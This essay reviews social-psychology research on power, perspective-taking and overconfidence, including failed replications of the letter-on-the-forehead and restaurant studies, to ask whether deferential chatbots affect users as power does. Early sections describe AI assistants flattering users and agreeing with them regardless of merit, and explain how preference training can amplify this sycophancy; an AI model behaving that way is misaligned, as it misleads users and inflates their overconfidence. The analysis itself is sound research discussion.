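# Does a deferential AI affect its users the way power affects people?

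## What power is and why a deferential AI might imitate it

In social psychology, power is control over outcomes that other people care about. Psychologists have reported that power makes people take less account of others' viewpoints and become overconfident. Some experiments have produced similar changes in people who had no power but felt powerful for a few minutes. Researchers have described something similar in chief executives whose staff agree with whatever they say.

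AI assistants (chatbots and voice-controlled programs that carry out requests in ordinary language) now obey, agree with and praise people who hold no position of authority. Does this treatment affect users the way power would?

Suppose a café owner is quarrelling with a supplier over late deliveries. She asks a chatbot for a stern letter, then a harsher one, and gets the first in seconds and the second without objection. When she writes that the supplier is obviously in the wrong, the chatbot agrees, although it has only her side of the story. She then shares her plan for a second café, which contains few figures, and the chatbot calls it thoughtful and well organized. Most people would think a human employee who behaved like this all day was frightened or wanted something.

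### Power, status and the sense of power

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". The resources can be pleasant, such as money and promotions, or unpleasant, such as punishments and dull tasks, but the other person has to care about them. A manager who picks the team for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to be on it. Power also shrinks when the weaker party can get the same thing elsewhere. A supplier who sells the only decent coffee beans in town has a lot of power over a café, but loses most of it if three competitors start selling them too.

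Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, uses the same definition and distinguishes this kind of power from personal power, the general ability to bring about the effects one wants. A chatbot adds to the café owner's personal power, as a dishwasher does. She has the first kind of power over the chatbot only if she controls something it values, and it is far from obvious that she does.

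Status is the respect and esteem a person receives from others. It often accompanies power, but someone can have one without the other, as with a respected retired judge who has no power or a disliked parking official who does. Magee and Galinsky associate deference from subordinates with status, and treat control over resources as the mark of power. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, likewise connects deference and appreciation with hierarchies of prestige. So when a chatbot compliments the café owner's plan, she might feel respected but not powerful, and research on power would then be a poor guide to how the compliment affects her.

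The sense of power is the feeling of being able to influence others. Psychologists usually measure it with the Personal Sense of Power Scale, an eight-item questionnaire. *It's All About Power*, which validates a German version, gives the example of an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without holding any formal position. That employee may still feel powerful. Conversely, Tost cites research on people who control a great deal but feel powerless. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (2025) separates the perceived ability to control others from the capacity to resist unwanted influence and stay autonomous. A chatbot user who no longer has to ask the bookkeeper for help could plausibly feel more autonomous without feeling any control over people.

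If felt power required real power, the idea of an AI that imitates power would fail at once. Much of the research assumes that it does not. Guinote describes three common ways of putting people in a powerful or powerless state:

- Researchers give participants a say over somebody's fate. In one study participants judged internship applicants, and the researchers told some that their judgment would count for 30% of the decision and others that it would count for nothing.
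- Participants play managers and subordinates, and the managers' evaluations set the subordinates' pay.
- Participants recall and write about an occasion when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. This is the usual form of power priming, a way of making people feel powerful or powerless for a short time.

Guinote reports that the different methods generally have similar effects. This gives some support to the comparison with AI, because a person writing about an old memory controls nobody. If a memory can produce these effects, an obedient machine might too. Tost is more cautious. She notes that other researchers have failed to reproduce some of the best-known findings in priming research, the wider field that includes power priming. She also cites her own experiment with Johnson, in which real control over resources and the mere feeling of power affected behavior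 differently.

### Obeying, agreeing and praising

Deference means obeying, agreeing with or praising someone regardless of merit. The chatbot in the example did all three when it wrote the harsher letter, took the owner's side against the supplier and complimented a thin plan. These behaviors are separate, since a program can carry out an order while warning that the order is foolish, or flatter someone while refusing a request.

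AI researchers use the word sycophancy for unwarranted agreement and praise, but not for obedience. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement and praise strictly enough to measure them. Agreement is sycophantic if a model repeats a user's false claim but answers the same question correctly when it is worded neutrally. The second condition rules out ignorance. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the user's claim is correct. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) further divides praise by whether it is for the person, their approach to the task, or the result. Most of the excessive praise it found was for results, like the compliment on the café plan.

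Plenty of agreement is harmless. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that politeness and cooperative dialogue can look like sycophancy and still be good for the user. The café owner may well be right about the supplier, so agreeing with her may be deserved. An engineer trying to fix a model has to distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved. The distinction may matter less for the user's psychology, since she often cannot tell which she is getting, and an unbroken run of deserved agreement might feel just as good.

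Developers deliberately train assistants to follow instructions, because an assistant that ignored them would be useless. Assistants' tendency to agree with users is partly a side effect of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user already believes, the reward model can learn a crude rule that agreement is good, and further training can strengthen it. This pressure is not uniform, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found the preferred answers only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common,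 and the widest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

### Perspective-taking and overconfidence

Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. The café owner does it if, before sending the letter, she considers how it will read to a supplier whose van has broken down and who may have already explained this to one of her staff. Researchers have measured perspective-taking in several ways. In the most famous test, people draw a letter of the alphabet on their own foreheads.

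Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. The first is overrating your own performance, as when a student thinks he got five out of ten quiz questions right but got only three. The second is overrating yourself relative to others, as when a student believes she had the best score in the class but half the class beat her. The third is being too sure that your answers are right. When people answer many questions like "How long is the Nile?" with ranges they are 90% certain contain the true figure, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

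Moore and Healy show that these errors are distinct, though psychologists have often treated them as one trait. People tend to overrate their own performance on hard tasks yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underrate their performance and believe they did better. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about other people's, so their guesses about themselves move towards what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others move further.

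This complicates research on AI. An assistant that makes a task feel easy could lead users to think they are better than other people, even if it gives them no sense of power. Different parts of deference may also affect different errors. Praise for a business plan most directly affects how good its author thinks it is, while constant agreement affects how sure she is of her facts.

### Two theories of why power changes thinking

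Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory in 2003. In Guinote's account of the theory, powerful people have more rewards and opportunities within reach, which activates the behavioral approach system, the system that motivates people to pursue what they want. Its activation draws their attention to rewards, improves their mood, makes their judgments quicker and more automatic, and loosens their restraint. People without power face more threats, punishments and constraints, which activate the behavioral inhibition system. This system interrupts what they are doing, makes them watchful and worsens their mood.

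Both effects follow fairly naturally, since someone who judges quickly and focuses on rewards will put less effort into seeing other people's perspectives and give less weight to what might go wrong. Guinote keeps the approach system but argues that power strengthens the pursuit of whatever goal is most important at the time, which is usually not pleasure. This helps explain some otherwise puzzling findings, such as one Tost cites from Overbeck and Park, that powerful people pay more attention to others when doing so serves their goals.

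This theory extends fairly easily to machines, though it wasn't developed for them, because rewards and an absence of threat do not have to come from a person. The café owner gets a letter, an agreement and a compliment, and meets no resistance. If that is enough to activate the approach system, she should act sooner, see more promise in the second café and rely more on her first impression of the supplier. But these rewards may be too small to have that effect. A vending machine also provides rewards without resistance, and nobody expects it to make people reckless. On this theory, a chatbot that praises its users should affect them more than one that silently obeys, since approval is itself a reward.

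In *The social distance theory of power* (2013), Magee and Smith argue that when two people depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one, who has more power, feels more distant. From this they derive predictions about how readily powerful people infer and respond to others' mental states, and how easily others influence them. They also argue that distance encourages abstract thinking, which focuses on the gist and leaves out the detail, and they use this to predict how sure people feel.

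The underlying intuition about dependence is older. As the University of Connecticut's *Power and Cognition* explains, people who need something from others watch them closely to anticipate what they will do. An employee learns to read the boss's moods, while the boss can get by without reading the employee's.

Researchers disagree about which theory has the better evidence. Tost judged that findings since 2003 had broadly supported the approach theory, whereas Magee and Smith saw limits in both what it could predict and the direct evidence for its mechanism. Their own account had a similar gap, as Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) noted in *Power Increases Social Distance* that there was little direct evidence for the link between power and distance when they ran five experiments on it. There is also contrary evidence on the outcome, since the University of Connecticut overview mentions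 research in which people in superior positions formed accurate impressions of others.

The social distance theory is harder to apply to a person commanding a machine than the approach theory, because its prediction rests on who depends on whom. The café owner may come to rely on the chatbot for every awkward letter, while it is hard to identify any way in which the chatbot depends on her. On that reading, she should feel no distance. If she instead feels that the program exists to serve her, she may feel distant from the program, which does no harm to the supplier. One possible cause of distance from other people is that the assistant replaces them. If it does what she used to ask her bookkeeper to do, she depends on the bookkeeper less, and by Magee and Galinsky's definition the balance of power between the two people has really shifted.

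An experiment could therefore help distinguish between the theories. If commanding a chatbot made people worse at reading a stranger, the approach theory would explain it more easily. The social distance theory would better explain a change confined to people whose help the user no longer needs.

### Feeling powerful over a machine

In their 2020 review, *Power and decision making*, the psychologists Fast and Schroeder describe two main ways that power influences decisions. It makes people more goal-oriented, and it activates the expectations that go with a social role, so that someone who feels like the boss starts to act as bosses are supposed to act. Throughout history, people have experienced power in dealings with other humans. Fast and Schroeder suggest that people may also feel powerful when they deal with some forms of AI, particularly autonomous digital assistants, because these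 can seem like "low-power humans". They leave open whether that feeling would have the same consequences as power over humans, and call for new theory and research.

The article is a proposal supported by a literature review. For a machine, the goal route seems more promising than the role route, because it requires only that the assistant remove obstacles. The role route requires the user to see the exchange as one between a superior and a subordinate. That was easy to imagine in 2020, when the typical digital assistant set timers and read out the weather. But current chatbots often know much more than the user about the subject being discussed, and expertise is one of the classic sources of power in a classification by French and Raven that Guinote reviews. A café owner who asks about tax law may feel more like a client or a pupil than a boss.

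The idea that a deferential AI might imitate power is easy to confuse with two others. The first is that people can use AI to exercise power over other people. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, discuss people who use AI to interview, manage or negotiate with others, and who can tell it how to do so. These users have power over other people, so the AI doesn't need to imitate it. The second is the sense of agency, the feeling of having made something happen. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) examines whether people have this feeling when a computer carries out their instruction. People can have it when they flip a light switch, so a study that found a strong sense of agency in chatbot users would not by itself show that they felt powerful.

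### The hypothesis in three links

For a deferential assistant to affect its user as power does, three things have to be true.

1. Deference produces felt power. A user whose assistant obeys, agrees and praises comes to feel more able to influence others, or at least feels powerful over the assistant.
2. Felt power changes thinking. The user takes other perspectives less readily or becomes overconfident in at least one of the three senses.
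3. The change reaches dealings with other people. It outlasts the conversation with the machine and shows up with the supplier, the bookkeeper or the family.

Each link can fail on its own. Users might feel powerful over a chatbot without thinking any differently, or they might grow careless about the chatbot's "viewpoint" but stay as considerate as ever towards humans.

The later changes, such as overconfidence, can occur without a sense of power. A person whose assistant tells her all day that her plans are excellent may come to believe it because she trusts the assistant. The assistant would then have made her overconfident without making her feel powerful. An experiment has to measure both the sense of power and overconfidence to tell these explanations apart.

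## The letter-on-the-forehead experiments: power and perspective-taking

The best-known evidence that power makes people worse at perspective-taking comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which the psychologists Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld published in 2006. They ran four experiments and a correlational study. The experiments began with the usual recall task. Some participants wrote about having power, and others wrote about lacking it or, in one experiment, about something neutral. Everyone then took a test of how well they allowed for another person's point of view.

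### The 2006 studies

In the first test, 57 participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. If you draw the letter as you would read it yourself, it appears backwards to anyone facing you. Galinsky's group treated this self-oriented E as a sign that the person had not spontaneously considered how others would see the letter. Among participants who had recalled having power, 33% drew the self-oriented E, compared with 12% of those who had recalled being in someone else's power.

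The test is quick and memorable, but crude. It has only two possible results, and someone in a hurry might draw the letter the easy way without being any less considerate than usual.

Two further experiments examined how people treat knowledge that others lack. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which repeated the first experiment, describes it in detail. In the original, 42 undergraduates imagined having a poor meal at an expensive restaurant with a colleague, whose friend had recommended it. The colleague then e-mailed the friend that the place had been "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants knew this was sarcasm, but the friend, who had not been at the meal, had no way of knowing. The participants judged how sincere the message would seem to the friend.

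Someone who forgets that the friend lacks the background will expect the sarcasm to come across. Participants who had recalled having power gave an average sincerity rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for those who had recalled lacking it. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations (d = 0.77), which psychologists would usually call a fairly large effect. As in the first experiment, the high-power group made less allowance for what other people did not know.

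In another experiment, participants judged people's emotions from photographs of their faces. Those who had recalled having power made more mistakes than those who had written about something neutral.

In the correlational study, which involved no priming, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about their own power scored lower on one about perspective-taking. This is weak evidence that power reduces perspective-taking, because people who think little about others may be more willing to seek power or to describe themselves as powerful.

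### What happened when others repeated them

Ebersole and colleagues ran the restaurant experiment as part of a large project on whether psychological effects vary over the academic semester. Students from 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada took part, along with a sample recruited online. The team asked the original researchers for their materials and for any conditions that might matter. The project is a strong test of a single finding, but its overall success rate is a poor guide to psychology in general, because the team deliberately included some recent, much-discussed findings that they thought might be fragile.

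With 2,969 participants, power had almost no effect. The high-power group averaged 3.75 and the low-power group 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −0.04 to 0.10. The original study's interval was very wide, from 0.12 to 1.41, but the two do not overlap. About one sample in twenty showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, which chance could easily produce. The amount people wrote about their memory also made no difference, as it might have if careless participants were the problem.

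The high-power group's average score was practically the same in 2006 and in the replication. The low-power group averaged a high score in the original study, which had only about twenty people in that group, but not in the replication. Comparing averages across different samples is imprecise, and chance is the simplest explanation for the change. But if the original result was more than chance, it seems to have come more from powerless people being careful than from carelessness among the powerful.

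The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organization that promotes open and reproducible research, lists only this one attempt to replicate *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, with the outcome "failed". That outcome is fair for the restaurant experiment, but Ebersole and colleagues did not ask anyone to draw a letter on their forehead.

In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead experiment in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio across all samples was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

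Comparing this with the original requires converting the percentages to odds. In 2006 the odds that a high-power participant drew the self-oriented E were 33 to 67, or about one to two. For a low-power participant they were 12 to 88, or about one to seven. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.6, where 1 would mean no difference. The same result becomes 0.28 if one counts the Es that other people could read.

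Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk do not state in their abstract which orientation of the letter they counted, so 0.85 could be a slight tendency against the prediction or in its favor. If it is in favor, inverting it gives a ratio of 1.18, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.82. The original estimate lies outside the interval either way. Even at 1.82, if 12% of powerless people drew the letter to read correctly from their own viewpoint, about 20% of powerful people would, compared with 33% in the original study.

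However, the original estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to about 14, because only about a dozen people in the whole experiment drew the self-oriented letter. The replications therefore mainly show how little the first experiment established, rather than contradict it. A small effect is still possible, but the replications give no good reason to believe in one.

Neither team repeated the experiment on reading faces.

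### The missing neutral group

Even if the forehead result had held up, it would not have shown that power makes people self-centered, because the experiment compared people who felt powerful with people who felt powerless and had no neutral group. If 12% of a neutral group had drawn the self-oriented letter, like the powerless group, then feeling powerful would have caused the difference. If 33% had drawn it, like the powerful group, then feeling powerful would have had no effect, and remembering a time when someone had power over them would have made the powerless group more alert to how they looked.

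Neither experiment on private knowledge compared high power with a neutral condition. Only the experiment on faces did, and it had no low-power group.

Many studies of power lack a control group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles. Of these, 64.4% compared only high power with low power, which is called a donut design because the middle is missing. Only 17% had a high-power, a low-power and a control group. The other 74 studies compared one kind of power with a control, and 71 of them used high power.

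A donut design compares high power with low power without a control group, so it cannot show which of the two produced a difference. Schaerer and colleagues reviewed how researchers had interpreted their donut studies and found that 52.5% attributed the effect to high power and 6.2% to low power. Low power may therefore explain much of what psychologists have attributed to high power.

Schaerer and colleagues argue that a neutral group need not fall between the high-power and low-power groups, though psychologists often assume it would. A boss and an employee may resemble each other more than either resembles a pair of equals, because both are in an unequal relationship and have reasons to think about what they can get out of the other. In two experiments, people low in power took less action than the powerful but treated others as a means to an end just as much. Researchers who compared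 only these two groups would find no difference in that second behavior and might wrongly conclude that power had no effect on it.

This matters for deferential assistants. A café owner who starts using an obedient chatbot begins with her usual sense of power, not from a position of being ordered about. Only a comparison between high power and a neutral condition is relevant to whether the chatbot raises her sense of power from there. If the old results came from powerlessness, an assistant could reproduce them only in people who otherwise feel powerless, by relieving that feeling and making them somewhat less watchful. That would be a different effect from the one people usually mean when they say that power corrupts.

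### Was the recall task at fault?

A replication can fail because the effect does not exist or because the method did not produce the intended state. Defenders of the research have mostly taken the second view. Galinsky, Rucker and Magee replied to the Many Labs result in the same journal with the two-page *Power and Perspective-Taking* (2016). A year later, Galinsky, Rucker and two colleagues published a much longer answer to doubts about the recall task.

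Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that recalling an experience of power affects people only if the memory comes easily. In an earlier, well-known study from 1991, people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness judged themselves less assertive than people who listed six, because they took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't assertive. Similarly, someone who struggles to remember being in charge may conclude that she isn't a powerful person.

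Lammers and colleagues tested this in four online experiments. In the first, with 97 participants, recalling an experience of power raised confidence among people who found the memory easy to retrieve but not among those who found it hard. The next two, with 146 and 100 participants, measured how quickly people would obey a landlord who asked them to move out, and whether they thought it acceptable to speed when late for an appointment. Recalling power had no significant effect on average in either experiment, but it did have an effect among people who remembered easily. In the fourth, the researchers varied the difficulty by asking for two memories or eight.

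This could explain some failed replications, but it does not explain the restaurant result very well. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking, so they cannot show that ease of recall matters for it. Most participants also found recall easy, with average ratings between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. For difficulty to explain the near-zero effect in Many Labs 3, thousands of people would have had to struggle with a task that the original 42 undergraduates and most of the Lammers participants managed comfortably. Several hundred of the Many Labs participants came from the same online platform that Lammers and colleagues used.

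The defense also implies that the method is much less dependable than its popularity suggests if recalling power has no average effect on a sample of ordinary adults, as in two of these four experiments. When researchers find an effect only in a subgroup, and measure the characteristic that defines the subgroup after measuring the outcome, other researchers need to replicate the result.

There was a similar dispute over another recall study, in which people remembered either having power over others or being free from others' influence. After Mayiwar and Lai repeated it in 2019, the original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported their own. They cited a difference in stereotyping between the two kinds of power. But the expected difference from the control group in how readily people pursue rewards had not appeared, which they attributed to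 a change in the instructions. They may be right, but the comparison with a neutral group was again the one in doubt. What a chatbot offers is closer to freedom from other people's influence than to authority over them.

### Assuming that others agree

A powerful person might try to consider what others think and feel but misjudge it by using themselves as the reference point. Overbeck and Droutman (2013), in *One for All*, call this self-anchoring. For example, an executive might announce a decision "for the good of the team" without having asked the team.

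In the first of three studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Presumptuous Power Holder*, 50 students thought of a group in which they were a leader or a member. They rated how well 90 traits, such as "intelligent" and "lazy", described themselves, and later judged whether the traits described the group. Those in the leader role were quicker to recognize a trait in the group if they had already claimed it for themselves, which suggests they were consulting their self-image. Oddly, this happened mainly with negative traits. In the second study, powerful people believed the group shared their attitudes about group matters.

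The third study used 90 people and 36 photographs of faces, cropped to show only the eyes. Powerful participants who were in a bad mood were more likely than powerless ones to see negative emotions that were not there.

In Utah Policy's interview-style account, *Study Shows Power Holders Project Own Traits and Attitudes Onto Groups*, Overbeck suggests that leaders do this because powerful people do not like to think of themselves as selfish, so they find it comforting to believe that the group wants what they want. This is plausible for attitudes and plans, but it is harder to see why a leader would find it comforting to believe that her whole team shares a fault such as laziness.

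These studies measure something closer to everyday leadership than the letter-on-the-forehead task does, but they are less independent of priming than they may seem. The eyes study used the usual recall task, and the traits study asked people to think about a group they already belonged to. The samples were also small. The eyes study had a neutral group, who wrote about their last trip to the grocery store, but Overbeck and Droutman accept that their results may reflect low power suppressing self-anchoring rather than high power increasing it.

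Later work gives that worry some support. In *The Power of Projection for Powerless and Powerful People*, Toma, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2017) had participants rate themselves on competence traits, such as "determined", and warmth traits, such as "friendly". They then put participants in a powerful or powerless frame of mind and asked them to rate another person on the same traits. If people who think themselves friendly also rate the other person as friendly, they are projecting. Power made no difference to how much people projected overall, but powerful participants projected their competence more than powerless ones did, and their warmth less.

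One of these experiments, with 75 students, included a neutral group. On competence, the strength of projection was 0.10 in the powerful group, 0.09 in the neutral group and −0.07 in the powerless group. Almost all of the difference was between the powerless group and the other two, although the sample was so small that the neutral group did not differ reliably from either. Without the neutral group, this result would have looked like further evidence that power makes people egocentric. On warmth, the powerful group projected less than the neutral group, the opposite of what one would expect if power simply made people project themselves onto others.

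### Are people of high rank worse at reading others?

Psychologists have tested whether people with more power are worse at working out what others feel, as they should be if power harms perspective-taking in general. The studies have covered real and assigned bosses, richer and poorer people, and more and less dominant personalities, and their pooled results show no single pattern.

People of higher socioeconomic status do better on standard tests that ask them to interpret recorded faces, voices or gestures. People whom an experimenter has put in a superior position are also better at recalling what others said. Dominant personality makes no overall difference on the standard tests, because people who are dominant in a responsible, empathic way are more accurate than average, while those who are dominant in an aggressive, egotistical way are less accurate. In live interaction, however,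 people assigned a superior role read the other person's cues less accurately, which fits the popular view.

The live studies look most like real power, but their result is in doubt because accuracy in a live pair depends on both people. An employee who is careful not to show annoyance will be hard to read, so her boss will score badly even if he is paying close attention. The boss has less reason to hide anything, so he will be easy to read. His low score may therefore reflect her caution rather than his indifference.

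How well people understand each other also depends on what they are trying to read. In experiments by the psychologist Sara Snodgrass, subordinates were better at sensing how the leader felt about them, while leaders were better at sensing how subordinates felt about themselves. This makes sense if people attend to what their role requires. An employee needs to know whether her boss is pleased with her, while a manager training someone needs to know whether that person is confused. On this view, powerful people keep their general ability to see other perspectives but stop using it when their role doesn't require it.

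That would also explain why different laboratories have found opposite effects. Galinsky's group reported that people who felt powerful made more mistakes in reading faces. Toma and colleagues cite later work by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall in which people with low power were less sensitive than those with high power.

Recent research supports other effects of power better than this one. A 2025 meta-analysis of 813 samples and almost 270,000 participants found good support for the approach-inhibition theory, with power affecting behavior largely through mood. This makes it hard to dismiss the whole field because one famous experiment failed. But better mood and less restraint are different from blindness to other people's views, so support for the theory does not make up for the forehead experiment's failure.

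### What survives

Little evidence remains for the strong claim that spending a few minutes remembering having power makes people markedly worse at seeing through others' eyes. The effects in its two best-known demonstrations shrank to almost nothing in larger samples. The experiment on faces is in a better position because it had the neutral comparison that the others lacked and neither replication team tested it. But it still deserves only modest trust, since it has not been repeated and it comes from the same article and uses the same method.

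It is easier to believe the narrower claim that people often do not bother to find out what someone thinks when they do not need to know, and that some leaders assume their group agrees with them. Holding real power for years could strengthen these habits. The failed replications are not evidence against this, because writing about a memory is a poor test of how controlling someone's salary affects people.

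They do weaken the argument that an obedient chatbot could make people self-centered because merely remembering power can. A year of daily agreement from a chatbot is a much longer exposure for the café owner than writing one short essay, and it may have effects that the essay did not. Researchers would have to show those effects directly, starting with whether she still considers how her letter will read to the supplier as carefully as she did before she had the chatbot.

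## Overconfident decisions and ignored advice: laboratory studies of power

Psychologists have better evidence that power makes people overconfident than that it blinds them to other people's viewpoints. In one set of experiments, people who felt powerful bet money on knowledge they did not have. In another, they made less use of advice that would have helped them. Some of these experiments used the same recall task as the letter-on-the-forehead studies, but others used assigned roles or the authority people had in their jobs.

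### Betting on bad answers

The simplest overconfidence score is a person's average confidence minus the share of questions they got right. Suppose the café owner answers ten questions about employment law and says how sure she is of each answer. Her confidence averages 80%, but only six of her answers are right, so her score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points of overconfidence. A score of zero means her confidence matches her results overall, and a negative score means she is underconfident.

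Researchers can also ask people to bet on their answers, so that they can lose money by being overconfident. For example, a bet might win a dollar if an answer is right and lose a dollar if it is wrong. Someone who thinks she has a 70% chance of being right expects to gain 40 cents on average, but if her real chance is 40%, she will lose an average of 20 cents.

*Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), by Nathanael Fast, Niro Sivanathan, Nicole Mayer and Adam Galinsky, reports five experiments, the first three of which used the recall task. The University of Southern California's business school describes the procedure in a press release, *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012). After writing about a time they had or lacked power, participants answered six factual questions, set a "confidence boundary" on how well they had done, and bet on their accuracy.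 Those who had recalled having power lost money, while those who had recalled lacking it bet more cautiously and did not.

In the fourth experiment, Fast and his colleagues measured how much power people had at work, and in the fifth they assigned participants to high-power or low-power roles. Participants with more power were again more overconfident, so the finding does not depend entirely on the recall task.

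The researchers interpret their results as excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's knowledge, but some of the bets fit that description poorly. Körner, Schütz and Petersen note in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024) that powerful participants were more willing to bet, before seeing extremely difficult questions, that they could answer them. Participants who had not read the questions had no answers to be too certain about, so they could only overestimate how well they would do, which Moore and Healy treat as a different error.

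How much people bet also depends on both their confidence and their willingness to take risks. If power loosens restraint, as the approach-inhibition theory holds, powerful people might bet more even if they judged their chances correctly. Asking people how well they think they did, as well as how much they want to bet, helps separate the two.

*Illusory Control* (2009), by Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, had already reported a related error. In three experiments, people with power thought they could influence outcomes beyond their reach. Two experiments used recall, and one cast participants as managers or subordinates. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008) describes a test in which participants predicted the roll of a die and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else roll. Everyone in the high-power group wanted to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group.

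Choosing to roll the die yourself isn't clearly a mistake, because it doesn't change the odds. People who have just recalled being under someone's control may also be more willing to let another person roll.

### Why the feeling matters

The 2012 experiments are especially relevant to AI because Fast and his colleagues tried to find out what connects power to overconfidence. In the third experiment, participants' sense of power statistically accounted for the link, but their mood did not. This is a slight problem for the approach-inhibition theory, in which good mood is one of the main effects of power.

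This kind of analysis cannot establish that feeling powerful caused the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned who recalled having power but not how powerful each person then felt. Something else that rises with the sense of power, such as self-esteem, could have caused it.

The last two experiments give stronger evidence because they tested cases where people had power but did not feel powerful. In the fourth experiment, power at work was no longer associated with overconfidence when people were not thinking about that power.

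In the fifth, participants answered yes-or-no questions that supposedly measured their aptitude for leadership. A computer then gave each a random score between "poor" and "excellent", and those with low scores read that they might be less competent than others. Everyone then bet on how well they would answer six trivia questions. The powerful participants lost more money than the powerless, except for those with low scores. Because the score was about leadership, the low scorers had learned nothing about how much trivia they knew. Doubt about whether they deserved to be in charge seems to have been enough to make them careful.

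Fast and his colleagues conclude that power makes people overconfident only if it makes them feel powerful. The feeling in these experiments always came from power over people, so the results do not show whether feeling powerful over a machine would also make people overconfident.

The fourth experiment suggests one reason a deferential AI might not affect its users the way power does. If power has to be on someone's mind to affect her, a chatbot's routine obedience may have very little effect. By the time the café owner asks for her hundredth letter, she may hardly ever think about being in charge of the chatbot.

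The fifth experiment suggests that praise could matter more than obedience. An assistant that carries out every order but points out mistakes in a user's figures gives her something like the low score, while one that calls every plan excellent gives her the high score each day. Fast advises people in power to surround themselves with people who "aren't afraid to challenge your ideas", and an assistant could be built to challenge its user's ideas while still following her orders.

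### Using other people's estimates

Psychologists often study advice with a simple procedure. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the café owner guesses that her second café will get 100 customers a day. Her bookkeeper says 140, and she settles on 110. She raised her guess by 10 when his was 40 higher, so the weight is 10/40 = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored him, 0.5 if she had averaged the two numbers, and 1 if she had adopted his.

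Averaging often helps because two people's errors partly cancel if one guesses too low and the other too high. If the café gets 125 customers, the owner's first guess of 100 was 25 too low and the bookkeeper's guess of 140 was 15 too high, but their average of 120 is only 5 too low. The owner's final answer of 110 is better than her first guess, but it is still 15 too low because she gave the bookkeeper's guess too little weight.

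The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would require dividing by zero. An agreeable assistant creates this situation. If the owner tells a chatbot she expects 100 customers and it replies that 100 sounds right, she may become more confident, but she has no different estimate to move toward. To find out whether the chatbot had made her less open to advice, a researcher would need to give her someone else's estimate that differed from her own.

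People generally give too little weight to advice, whether or not they have power. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, Kelly See and colleagues (2011) examined whether power makes this worse. In their most informative experiment, 254 adults online estimated the value of the coins in three jars from photographs. The researchers then varied power by asking participants to write about having it, lacking it, or, in a neutral group, everything they had eaten in the past 72 hours. Participants then rated their confidence in their estimates, saw another person's answers and could revise their own.

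The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 in the neutral group and 0.28 in the low-power group. Its confidence averaged 4.32 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.96 and 3.90. Everyone had made their first estimates before the recall task, so recalling power could not have improved those estimates, and the extra confidence had no basis.

The low-power and neutral groups had similar results and only the high-power group differed, so feeling powerful seems to have caused the difference. The evidence is not overwhelming, however. If power had no effect on confidence, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the high-power and neutral groups in nearly 5% of experiments.

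The effect on behavior is also modest. In the café example, someone who gave advice a weight of 0.19 would raise an estimate of 100 customers to about 108, and someone in the neutral group would raise it to about 111. Both would stop well short of the average. People already gave advice too little weight, and power made this slightly worse.

The quality of the advice probably matters more. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Of the characteristics they examined, only information suggesting how good the advice was independently predicted how much weight people gave it. In See and colleagues' two experiments, participants who thought more highly of the adviser also moved further towards the advice.

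See and colleagues argue that power reduces advice-taking because it raises confidence. In the coin experiment, confidence explained only a little of the effect. The standardized coefficient linking power to the weight of advice was −0.16, and it was still −0.14 after the researchers took confidence into account. Perspective-taking, which they measured with a questionnaire, did not explain the rest. Confidence accounted for closer to half of the link in their two studies of undergraduates.

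### Does ignoring advice make people less accurate?

In the coin experiment, the advice was always the correct answer rounded to the nearest dollar, so anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse. See and colleagues ran a fairer test in which 126 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. The advice came from students who had done the task earlier, and it varied in quality.

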